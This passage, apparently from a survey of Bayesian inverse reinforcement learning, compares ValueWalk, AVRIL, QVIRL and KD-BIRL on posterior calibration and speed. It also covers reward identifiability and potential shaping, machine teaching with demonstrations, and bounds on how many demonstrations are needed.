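At 144 states, better proposals make the sampler 13 times faster, and switching to Q-values makes it another 24 times faster. A thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk 68 hours and ValueWalk 13 minutes. Statistical tests on the nine-state grid found no significant difference between the two methods' posteriors.

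Those posteriors had more complex shapes than bell curves. The nine-state grid had a goal worth 10, where the episode ended, and a hazard worth $-30$. After 50 state-action pairs, the goal's reward could still be positive or mildly negative. It could be negative only if other squares were too, since a demonstrator might then hurry to the exit to escape them. The hazard's reward had a long tail on one side, and some pairs of rewards were tightly correlated. An approximation that treats each reward as an independent bell curve would miss these features.

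ValueWalk can also handle continuous states by using a small neural network for the Q-values, but it took between 2 and 19 hours on three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft. A learner that checks for sufficiency after every demonstration has to update the posterior each time. In their work on active learning, Bajgar and colleagues ran the sampler from scratch at every step.

### AVRIL

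Variational inference replaces the random walk with an optimisation. The designer chooses a family of distributions $q$, typically Gaussian, and a program searches for the member closest to the posterior. Closeness here means a low Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The program can't compute the divergence from the unknown posterior, but it can minimise it indirectly by maximising the evidence lower bound,

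$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log P(D \mid R)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,P(R)\big).$$

The first term rewards distributions that explain the demonstrations, and the second penalises departures from the prior.

The bound still contains $P(D \mid R)$ and therefore seems to require planning. Chan and van der Schaar's method, Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), gets round this with two neural networks that train together. One gives a mean and a variance for the reward of each state or state-action pair, and the other gives a single Q-value for each action. For each recorded step from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$, the objective adds

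$$\log \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}} - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R(s,a))\,\|\,P(R(s,a))\big) + \lambda \log q\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\big).$$

The last term connects the networks by favouring reward distributions that make $Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$, the reward implied by the Q-values, likely. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of this term.

AVRIL needs only one round of training and no model of the environment. Chan and van der Schaar applied it to records of intensive-care patients, where trying out policies on people would be unethical. It predicted when doctors would use a ventilator, with or without antibiotics, more accurately than the other methods they tested. This is evidence about the policy, but the doctors' true reward is unknown, so the records can't be used to check whether AVRIL's uncertainty about that reward was right.

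One reason to doubt it is that many different sets of Q-values could explain the same demonstrations, and AVRIL keeps only one. The remaining spread in the reward then depends heavily on $\lambda$. If a reward has a standard normal prior and the Q-values imply a reward of exactly 0, maximising the last two terms gives $q$ a variance of $1 - \lambda$ when $\lambda$ is below 1, and 0 otherwise. A designer can therefore choose $\lambda$ to get any level of uncertainty between the prior's and none, whatever the demonstrator did.

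Experiments show the same sensitivity. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues ran AVRIL on a nine-state grid where the correct standard deviations, according to ValueWalk, were between 40 and 64 in five of the states. With $\lambda = 0.2$, AVRIL gave these states standard deviations below 0.2. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 pushed eight of the nine standard deviations below 0.001, while lowering it to 0.1 roughly returned the prior. The collapse can begin well below $\lambda = 1$ when several actions share one reward, because the last term is then counted several times. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues note that Chan and van der Schaar give no guidance on choosing $\lambda$.

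### QVIRL

Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning (QVIRL), which Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues presented in August 2026, uses variational inference for speed. It fits a distribution over Q-values and derives the distribution over rewards from it, the same reversal that ValueWalk uses.

The Q-values have a joint Gaussian distribution. In larger problems, a neural network maps each state-action pair to a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. Pairs with similar embeddings get highly correlated Q-values. The correlations matter because adding the same number to every Q-value in a state leaves the demonstrator's choice probabilities there unchanged. The demonstrations may therefore greatly reduce uncertainty about the differences between Q-values while leaving their common level uncertain, and independent Gaussians can't represent that.

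Computing rewards from Q-values requires the maximum Q-value over the next state's actions, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses Charles Clark's 1961 approximation. The maximum of two Gaussian variables has exact formulas for its mean and variance, so Clark's method replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. It then repeats this step with that Gaussian and the next variable until it has included every action. Under this approximation, the reward is a sum of Gaussian terms, so it is Gaussian too.

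A cruder method uses the distribution of whichever action has the highest mean. If two actions have independent Q-values with mean 0 and variance 1, their maximum has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68. Clark's method reproduces both, while the cruder one gives 0 and 1. The cruder method undervalues the next state, so it overestimates the reward for reaching it. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues still found that it works well in most cases, and they recommend it as a starting point for anyone writing their own version.

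The likelihood needs another approximation, since averaging a softmax over Gaussian Q-values has no exact formula either. For two actions $a$ and $b$, QVIRL divides the gap between their mean Q-values by

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{3\beta^2}{\pi^2}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)\big)}$$

before applying the softmax. Uncertainty about the gap therefore pulls the predicted probabilities towards an even split. With $\beta = 1$ and a mean gap of 2, a learner that is certain of the gap predicts the better action with probability 0.88. If the variance of the gap is 3.3, the prediction falls to 0.80.

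Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log p(a \mid s; \theta) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q_R(R;\theta)\,\|\,P(R)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters, $p(a \mid s;\theta)$ is the averaged softmax and $q_R$ is the derived distribution over rewards. This differs slightly from the evidence lower bound, which averages the logarithm of the likelihood. QVIRL takes the logarithm of the average, and that penalises uncertainty less.

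On a finite map with known dynamics, the loss has no free weight like AVRIL's $\lambda$. In continuous problems, the program can compare the reward distribution with the prior only at sampled points, and the designer must choose how much weight to give that comparison. A method that estimates uncertainty accurately on small maps therefore may not do so in larger problems.

### Estimating the likelihood from other tasks

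*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids planning by using demonstrations from earlier tasks whose reward functions are known. It uses kernel density estimation to estimate how likely an action is under a candidate reward, based on similar state-action pairs from the earlier tasks, with more weight on pairs whose reward function was close to the candidate. The likelihood contains no Q-values, so an MCMC sampler can evaluate it directly. Mandyam and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data that cover the possible rewards well enough, the posterior converges to the set of rewards that explain the behaviour equally well.

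The method performs poorly when the reward has many parameters. On a five-by-five grid with a separate reward for each square, the posterior mean correctly put the highest reward in the top right corner but was inaccurate for some other squares. Mandyam and colleagues therefore use a few features. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, they compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features, and with fewer than 1,000 state-action pairs from the new task, their method had lower regret than AVRIL. They treat a more concentrated posterior as better, and they did not measure how often its intervals contained the true values.

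### Do the intervals contain the truth?

A 90% credible interval is a range that contains 90% of the posterior probability. If the posterior is well calibrated, the true reward should fall inside such intervals about 90% of the time.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues tested this on 100 random 8×8 gridworlds. They drew each square's reward from a Gaussian with mean $-1$ and gave the learner the same Gaussian as its prior. The demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 2$, and the learner knew $\beta$ and the dynamics. The learner received five trajectories of at most five steps, so the demonstrations covered no more than 25 of the 64 squares. The reference posterior consisted of 5,000 samples from ValueWalk. They ran an improved version of AVRIL that uses the dynamics, with $\lambda$ tuned on ten other grids to match ValueWalk as closely as possible.

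| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density of the true reward (higher is better) | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's action predictions | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

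AVRIL's 90% intervals missed the true reward almost half the time. ValueWalk's shortfall of about one percentage point is small, but chance would not easily explain it. One possible cause is that the experimenters ended the episode at the squares with the highest rewards, a pattern that the prior doesn't include.

The good figures for ValueWalk and QVIRL need some care. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images* (2025) points out that correct coverage is necessary but not sufficient, because a method that ignored the data and returned the prior would pass. That is true here because the true rewards were drawn from the prior. Log density is a stricter test because it is higher for narrow distributions that are also right, but the methods' scores are not far from the prior's, which would be about −2.52 if the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 3 and the figures are averages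 per square. A few short trajectories evidently provide little information about most individual squares.

QVIRL does less well in the last row, where its predictions of what the demonstrator would do differ from ValueWalk's almost as much as AVRIL's do. Coverage also concerns one reward at a time, whereas regret depends on sums of rewards along whole routes, and therefore on how those rewards are correlated.

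### What the policies earned

The earlier comparison of mean and cautious policies came from this experiment and used ValueWalk's posterior. The table below adds the policies derived from QVIRL and AVRIL, on the same scale from 0 (random) to 100 (optimal under the true reward). The cautious policies maximise the average return over the worst tenth of the posterior, a quantity called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). The last two columns use ValueWalk's posterior for every method.

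| Policy | Return under the true reward | Average over the posterior | Worst tenth of the posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

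QVIRL's mean policy earned nearly as much as ValueWalk's. Its cautious policy lowered average return by 17 points but raised return in the worst tenth of cases by less than one point. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues infer that QVIRL reproduces the tails of the posterior less accurately than its mean. This matters for judging whether demonstrations are sufficient, because that judgement is about the tail. AVRIL's mean policy did worse than acting at random, and its cautious policy did better than its mean policy on every measure.

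The best policy for the true reward scores badly under the posterior because it crosses squares that no demonstration visited, where the posterior allows for negative rewards.

In the first row, ValueWalk's policy had an average return of 112.1 over the posterior but only 75.4 under the true reward. With an exact posterior and a common scale, these figures should agree on average. Here the scale differs between grids and depends on the true reward, which could explain some or all of the gap. Still, the table does not show that a posterior with accurate intervals for single rewards also accurately predicts how well a policy will do.

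QVIRL's main advantage is that it runs on problems too large for MCMC. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues trained it on the raw images of two Atari video games, with 20 complete demonstrations per game. They compared it with AVRIL, behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, a leading imitation method that does not estimate a distribution over rewards. In Pong, QVIRL scored 19.7, IQ-Learn 20.0, behavioural cloning 19.1 and AVRIL −5.2. In Space Invaders, QVIRL scored 701, IQ-Learn 740, behavioural cloning 597 and AVRIL 658. Training QVIRL on one graphics processor took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders.

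These scores show that QVIRL can play, but they don't test its posterior. The only evidence about the posterior is how well QVIRL predicted the demonstrator's actions in held-out trajectories. Its average log-likelihood was −2.09 in Pong and −5.19 in Space Invaders, much better than the other methods. But both games have six actions, so if these are averages per action, guessing uniformly would score −1.79, which is better than any of the methods did.

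### How overconfidence ends the demonstrations too soon

To check whether its demonstrations are sufficient, a learner looks at the spread of regret over its posterior. If the posterior is too wide, the learner requests demonstrations it doesn't need. If the posterior is narrow but concentrated on the wrong rewards, every plausible reward appears to favour the same policy, so the learner stops requesting demonstrations.

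This can happen on the red-tile map after a single detour. The posterior mean is about 5.5, and the best policy for that cost is to go round from A and cross from B. Suppose an approximation gets this mean right but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1. Nearly all of its probability then lies on costs between 5 and 6, where the policy has no regret, so the learner declares the demonstrations sufficient. But under the correct posterior, there is a 53% chance that the cost is 1 or 8 and the regret is 1.

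Drawing more samples from the collapsed distribution would not help. Trinh and colleagues adjust their estimate of regret upwards in case a limited number of samples gives an unlucky draw, but this can't correct for sampling from the wrong posterior. In a related use, Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL's narrow posteriors made its uncertainty too unreliable for choosing which demonstration to request.

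Bajgar, Abate and colleagues suggest using ValueWalk to check faster approximations, since with enough computing time its samples come from the true posterior. A designer could run this check on a reduced version of the task before using the approximation to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations. No such reference is available for the Atari games, and it is unknown how well calibrated QVIRL's reward posterior is on them.

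## What demonstrations can and cannot settle about the reward

Even an exact posterior based on unlimited demonstrations cannot separate two reward functions under which the demonstrator would behave identically. Such reward functions form a reward equivalence class, whose size depends on how the demonstrator chooses actions, on the dynamics, and on what the learner already knows about the reward.

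### Why a perfect demonstrator reveals less

A demonstrator who never errs crosses the red tile from both A and B whenever the cost is below 3, so no number of journeys can distinguish a cost of 1 from a cost of 2. The four candidate costs therefore fall into three classes: 1 and 2 together, 4 alone and 8 alone.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes at a rate that depends on how much they lose. With $\beta = 1$, it goes round from A on 12% of journeys if the cost is 1 and on 27% if the cost is 2, so enough journeys will separate the two. If $p$ is the long-run share of detours from A, the cost is exactly

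$$r = 3 + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the same observation about people who compare pairs of trajectories. Error-free comparisons show only which trajectory is better, while comparisons with Boltzmann noise also show how much better it is. They warn that inferring how much better depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having infinite data.

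The formula also needs a value for $\beta$, which demonstrations from both A and B would give on this map because the weight on length is already known. The log-odds of a detour are $\beta(r-3)$ at A and $\beta(r-6)$ at B, so they differ by $3\beta$. If the demonstrator takes the detour on 73% of journeys from A and 12% from B, the log-odds are 1 and −2, which gives $\beta = 1$ and $r = 4$. Without a known reward weight to set the scale, the demonstrations determine only $\beta$ times the reward.

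A perfect demonstrator leaves far more about the reward undetermined in larger problems. Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal in every state. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is one such change, but others are much more drastic. If each state has one optimal action, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others explains the policy perfectly, whatever the demonstrator wanted.

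### Potential shaping

One kind of ambiguity survives even when the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the learner knows $\beta$. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. Andrew Ng and colleagues described this change, known as potential shaping, in 1999. The agent receives the discounted potential of each state it enters and pays the potential back when it next acts. Along any path, these amounts cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every Q-value in a state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the gaps between actions stay the same.

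Suppose there are two states, X and Y, and the agent can stay or move to the other state. The discount factor is 0.5, and the only reward is 1 for staying in Y. We then shape this reward with a potential of 0 at X and 4 at Y.

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q-value | Shaped Q-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in X | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Move from X to Y | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
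| Stay in Y | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Move from Y to X | 0 | −4 | 0.5 | −3.5 |

Staying in Y earns a positive reward under the original reward function and a negative one under the shaped function, but the shaped function also gives the agent 2 for entering Y and −4 for leaving. Under both functions, the two actions differ in value by 0.5 in X and 1.5 in Y, so with $\beta = 1$ the demonstrator moves out of X 62% of the time and stays in Y 82% of the time.

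Adding the same number to every reward is potential shaping with a constant potential. It does not change the optimal policy if the task goes on forever, but it can if the agent controls when the task ends. An agent that earns an extra 10 for every step in a maze may prefer never to leave. The definition of potential shaping therefore requires the potential to be zero in terminal states.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the whole equivalence class for a close relative of the Boltzmann demonstrator. Theirs maximises its reward plus a bonus, weighted by $\lambda$, for acting unpredictably. If it follows the policy $\pi$, then for any function $v$ there is exactly one reward function that produces this policy and has $v$ as its value function:

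$$R(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Counting the unknowns makes the result plausible. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards, but the policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves one free number per state. In the example, there are four rewards and two observed probabilities, and the two free numbers correspond to the potentials of X and Y.

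Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator leaves the same ambiguity. If the reward can also depend on the state that an action leads to, the demonstrations reveal only its average over the possible next states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis of Cao and colleagues to continuous states and actions, and notes that rewards are also undetermined in situations the demonstrator has no chance of reaching.

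For a Bayesian learner, the prior alone therefore determines how probability is divided within a class. The two rewards in the table give every demonstration the same likelihood, so the ratio of their posterior densities equals the ratio of their prior densities, however many demonstrations the learner sees. If each of the four rewards has an independent standard normal prior, the density of the original reward is about 22,000 times that of the shaped one.

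Knowing something about the form of the reward can shrink the class. If the learner knew that the reward depended only on the current state, shaping would have to add the same amount to both actions in each state. In the example, that requires X and Y to have equal potentials, which leaves only the constant shift. On the red-tile map, the two features and the known weight on length rule out shaping altogether.

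### What a deadline reveals

When a demonstrator in X knows that the task is about to end, its last choice depends only on the immediate rewards. Under the original reward these are both 0, so with $\beta = 1$ it moves half the time, compared with 88% of the time under the shaped reward. A learner that knows the deadline can therefore tell the two rewards apart.

In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) worked out when this is enough if the demonstrator is like that of Cao and colleagues and each action has only one possible outcome in a given state. They draw a graph with one node for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. If every node can be reached from every other and the deadline is long enough, the demonstrations determine every reward up to a common constant exactly when no whole number above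 1 divides the length of every loop in the graph.

An action that leaves the agent where it is creates a loop of length 1, so one such action is enough. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists to build a maze in which a mouse can stay put if they want to infer what motivates it. On a chequered board where the agent must move to a square of the other colour at every step, all loops have even length. Cao and colleagues show that one can then add $c$ to every reward on black squares and subtract $c/\gamma$ from every reward on white squares without affecting behaviour.

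Randomness can make even more of the reward impossible to infer. Kim and colleagues give the example of an environment in which the next state is completely random whatever the agent does. One state could be worth 10 more than the others, but the agent can't make reaching it any more likely, so its behaviour gives no evidence of the extra reward.

### Demonstrations in several environments

Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations from two environments are often enough to remove the remaining ambiguity, provided the demonstrator has the same reward in both and the environments differ in their dynamics or discount factor. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of reward shaping. The reward stays ambiguous if shaping it with one potential in the first environment gives the same result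 as shaping it with a different potential in the second. If only constant shifts can do this, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

Raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the two rewards in the table lead to different behavior. Under the original reward, a perfect demonstrator still goes to Y and stays there. Under the shaped reward, staying in Y now has a total value of −10, while leaving for X has a value of −4, so a perfect demonstrator leaves Y and then stays in X.

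In practice, the two environments must also be different enough. Cao and colleagues recover the reward by solving a system of linear equations, and if the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated action probabilities can cause large errors in the recovered reward.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what a learner could find out about the reward if it could choose the environments in which it observes a perfect demonstrator. They assume that the reward depends only on the state. With a complete set of environments, the learner could find out everything about the reward except its zero point and unit. They argue that these don't matter, just as it doesn't matter whether we count money in dollars or cents.

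The method has two stages. The learner first finds the best and worst states by building environments that make the demonstrator choose between pairs of states and eliminating the losing candidates. For each remaining state, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst otherwise. If the best state is worth 1, the worst 0 and the current state 0.3, the demonstrator takes the gamble when the chance of reaching the best state exceeds 30%. Each choice halves the range of possible values for a state's reward, and one environment can test all the states at once. Ten rounds of these choices locate every reward to within a thousandth.

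The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. But each observation is a complete optimal policy in an environment that the learner has designed without restriction. In a physical setting such as a kitchen, nobody can choose freely where each action leads and with what probability.

Amin and Singh also consider a learner that can only add or remove walls in a 10×10 maze. One state was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the estimated reward was off by more than 5 in at least one state, even for the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and settings. For example, an agent that always takes the shortest path to a goal may also like a place it passes on the way, and only a maze with different walls will show this. Their algorithm picks the maze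 that is guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions. They prove that it needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

### What the posterior converges to

Mandyam and colleagues state the limit of unlimited data as a theorem about the posterior of KD-BIRL, their kernel-density method. They treat two rewards as equivalent if they give the same probability to every observation. Let $R^*$ be the true reward, $n$ the number of state-action pairs from the new task and $m$ the number from earlier tasks. For every $\varepsilon > 0$,

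$$P\big(\|p(\cdot \mid R) - p(\cdot \mid R^*)\|_1 < \varepsilon \,\big|\, D\big) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n, m \to \infty,$$

where the norm measures the total difference between the two distributions over state-action pairs. In words, nearly all the posterior probability ends up on rewards that predict almost the same behaviour as the true one.

The theorem requires the prior to give some probability to rewards whose predictions are arbitrarily close to the truth. It also assumes that the set of possible rewards is closed and bounded, and that the earlier tasks cover that set well enough. Mandyam and colleagues point out that they prove convergence but not how fast it happens, so the result can't be used to work out how many demonstrations are enough.

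Their experiments use a looser standard of equivalence than their theorem. On the five-by-five grid, the posterior mean was wrong about some squares, but they still place it in the equivalence class of the true reward because an agent that followed it would head for the correct corner. Under the theorem's definition, two rewards are equivalent only if they predict the same probabilities, so leading to the same corner is not enough.

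### Knowing the policy without knowing the reward

None of this ambiguity matters for a learner that only has to act well in the environment where it saw the demonstrations. Shaping lowers the value of every policy from a state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, including the best one. The difference between the two values is therefore unchanged:

$$\mathrm{EVD}(\pi, R') = \mathrm{EVD}(\pi, R).$$

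Demonstrations may never determine whether staying in Y is worth 1 or −1, but they can establish that moving to Y and staying there has no regret. A learner that requested demonstrations until it was certain of every reward would never stop requesting them.

A learned reward that produces optimal behavior can stop doing so when the dynamics change. Suppose the discount factor of 0.5 represents a 50% chance that the task ends after each step. A robot that has learned the shaped reward acts optimally. If the chance of ending then drops to 10%, the discount factor becomes 0.9, and the robot's best plan under the shaped reward is to stay in X. That plan earns nothing under the true reward, while the best policy earns 9 starting from X and 10 starting from Y. The robot's regret rises from zero to the highest possible, although neither its reward nor the demonstrator's has changed.

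Rewards that depend on where an action lands are even less safe to transfer. Suppose a jump reaches the far bank 90% of the time, for a reward of 10, and ends in a ditch 10% of the time, for a reward of −50. The average is 4. A reward of 0 for the bank and 40 for the ditch has the same average, so demonstrations can't rule it out. If rain reverses the two probabilities, the average falls to −44 under the true reward but rises to 36 under the alternative. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the dynamics have changed, for any average you choose, some reward function implies that average and fits the original demonstrations equally well.

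A learner that keeps the whole posterior can detect this danger by computing regret in the new environment, provided the prior has left enough probability on the other rewards in the class. It cannot do this if it keeps only one reward function.

### The smallest set that teaches the task

A teacher who knows the reward can ask which demonstrations would rule out the most alternatives. With feature-based rewards and a perfect demonstrator, each demonstrated action $a$ in state $s$ gives one constraint for every other action $b$:

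$$w^\top\big(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\big) \ge 0.$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the discounted total of each feature that the agent collects by taking $a$ in state $s$ and following the optimal policy afterwards. Each constraint keeps only the weights on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. The weights that satisfy every constraint are the ones that explain the demonstrations.

On the red-tile map, a detour from A shows that $r$ is at least 3, and a detour from B shows that it is at least 6. If the true value of $r$ is 8, one detour from B teaches the learner everything it needs, but no number of detours from A can show it what to do at B. If $r$ is 4, the teacher needs two demonstrations, a detour from A and a crossing from B.

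Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work through a case in which both weights are unknown. The map has two rows of three cells, with the exit at the top left and a grey cell next to it. The other cells are white. The discount factor is 0.9, and the optimal policy avoids the grey cell from everywhere else. Let $w_0$ be the weight of a white cell and $w_1$ that of the grey one. From the top right corner, the way round through the bottom row is worth at least as much as the short cut if

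$$w_0(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4) \ge w_0 + \gamma w_1 + \gamma^2 w_0,$$

which simplifies to $2.539\,w_0 \ge w_1$. The agent also heads for the exit without delay, so $w_0 \le 0$. The grey cell must therefore be at least 2.539 times as bad as a white one, and a single demonstration from the top right corner establishes both constraints.

A demonstration from the bottom right corner is much less informative. From there, the routes through and around the grey cell are equally long, so avoiding the cell shows only that $w_1 \le w_0$. The remaining weights cover an angle of 45°, but only 21.5° of this is compatible with the full policy. If all the remaining directions were equally likely, the learner would have a 52% chance of choosing weights that send it through the grey cell when it starts from the top right.

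Brown and Niekum's algorithm finds a small teaching set in larger problems. It first computes the optimal policy and all the constraints that policy implies, then discards constraints that follow from others. Next, it generates a demonstration from each possible starting state and repeatedly adds to the set the one that covers the most uncovered constraints, which is the standard greedy method for set cover. The algorithm may not find the smallest set, but it is fast because it never has to solve an inverse problem.

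They compared it with an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, which picks demonstrations to shrink the estimated volume of the remaining weights. The test used 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features, and each demonstration was a single state-action pair. The earlier method estimates volume from random points, so the table gives its results for three sample sizes.

| Method | Pairs chosen | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Seconds |
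| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volume, 100,000 points | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 1 million points | 6.7 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10 million points | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 |

The volume method stopped too early. If two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, the two resulting constraints leave only reward weights that make the actions exactly equal in value. These weights lie on a flat slice with no volume, so the method measures zero uncertainty, even if weights in the slice lead to very different policies. Random sampling also tends to miss small regions when there are many features.

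### Showing and doing

These teaching sets come from an algorithm that knows the reward and the learner's method. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested whether people also choose more informative demonstrations when they mean to teach. In both experiments, some participants earned a bonus for doing the task well. The others were told that a partner would watch their moves and that part or all of their bonus would depend on how well the partner then did.

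In the first experiment, the 59 participants analyzed had to reach one of three goals on a grid. For two of the goals, some routes made it clear early which goal the person was heading for. Participants who were teaching took such a route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task.

The second experiment, with 58 participants in the analysis, used coloured tiles that were either safe or deducted two points. The teachers visited a wider variety of safe colours and often went back and forth over them. They returned to a previous position 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 times for the others. This didn't reduce their earnings, because safe tiles carried no penalty. A standard algorithm that looks for the single best-fitting reward came closer to the true weights when it learned from the teachers than from the others, although it had no information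 about the teachers' intentions.

A learner that does know it is being taught can infer still more. Ho and colleagues model a teacher who chooses a demonstration $j$ according to how strongly it would convince an ordinary Bayesian learner of the true reward:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P(R \mid j')^{\alpha}},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means a more careful choice. On the red-tile map with $\beta = 1$, one detour from B would raise the probability that the cost is 8 from 25% to 86%, while one from A would raise it only to 47%. A teacher who knows that the cost is 8 would therefore usually start at B. If the teacher is free to choose any action from either place and $\alpha = 1$, a learner that sees a detour from A should now give a cost of 4 a probability of 41% and a cost of 8 only 36%. The most probable cost has changed from 8 to 4, and with it the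 best action at B.

Brown and Niekum built a Bayesian learner on a similar principle. It multiplies the usual likelihood by a term that favours rewards for which the demonstrations would have been well chosen for teaching. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, with 50 random reward functions, it learned from informative demonstrations more efficiently than ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

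The same inference can mislead a learner whose demonstrator is not teaching. In the running example, the three journeys started at A by chance. A learner that assumed the starting place was deliberate would lower its probability that the cost is 8 without good reason.

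## Bounding the regret of a learned policy without knowing the reward

A learner can bound its regret even when the demonstrations leave the reward undetermined. One approach compares how much of each feature the learned policy and the demonstrator collect, and gives a bound that holds for every possible set of reward weights. The Bayesian approach gives little importance to reward weights that the demonstrations make implausible, so it needs far fewer demonstrations, but its guarantee is weaker.

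### Fixing the number of demonstrations in advance

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm brings the learned policy's value within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's by matching the demonstrator's discounted feature totals. The true totals are unknown, so the algorithm estimates them by averaging over $m$ observed trajectories, and Abbeel and Ng worked out how large $m$ must be.

Their proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. If $m$ independent values all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from the true mean by more than $\tau$ is at most $2e^{-2\tau^2 m}$. A feature that lies between 0 and 1 has a discounted total between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying the total by $1-\gamma$ brings it into the required range. With $k$ features, the probability that at least one average is off by more than $\tau$ is at most $2ke^{-2\tau^2 m}$.

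Abbeel and Ng reserve half of $\varepsilon$ for this estimation error and the other half for the algorithm's failure to match the estimate exactly. The estimation error stays within $\varepsilon/2$ if each feature total is within $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$ of the truth, which means $\tau = (1-\gamma)\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$. Setting $2k e^{-2\tau^2 m}$ equal to the permitted failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

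$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

For a gridworld with four features, a discount factor of 0.95, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires 1,624,056 trajectories, because each scaled average must be accurate to within 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* treats the problem as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make this policy look worst relative to the demonstrator. If the designer knows which features are good and which are bad, the resulting policy can be better than the demonstrator's. Their formula for the number of trajectories has 18 in the numerator instead of $2k$, where $k$ is the number of features, so it requires fewer trajectories when there are more than nine features. With four features, it requires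 more trajectories (3,654,126).

Trinh and colleagues compare these two figures with their own method, which typically needs at most a few dozen demonstrations in a small gridworld. The comparison exaggerates the difference because they list the figures under a normalised regret of 0.1 (explained below), while the formulas treat 0.1 as a difference in raw return. If a random policy's return were 5 below the best policy's, a normalised regret of 0.1 would be a raw regret of 0.5, and the first figure would drop to 64,963. The formulas also count whole trajectories, while Trinh and colleagues count single state-action pairs. Even so, 64,963 trajectories are too many to demonstrate to a robot in practice.

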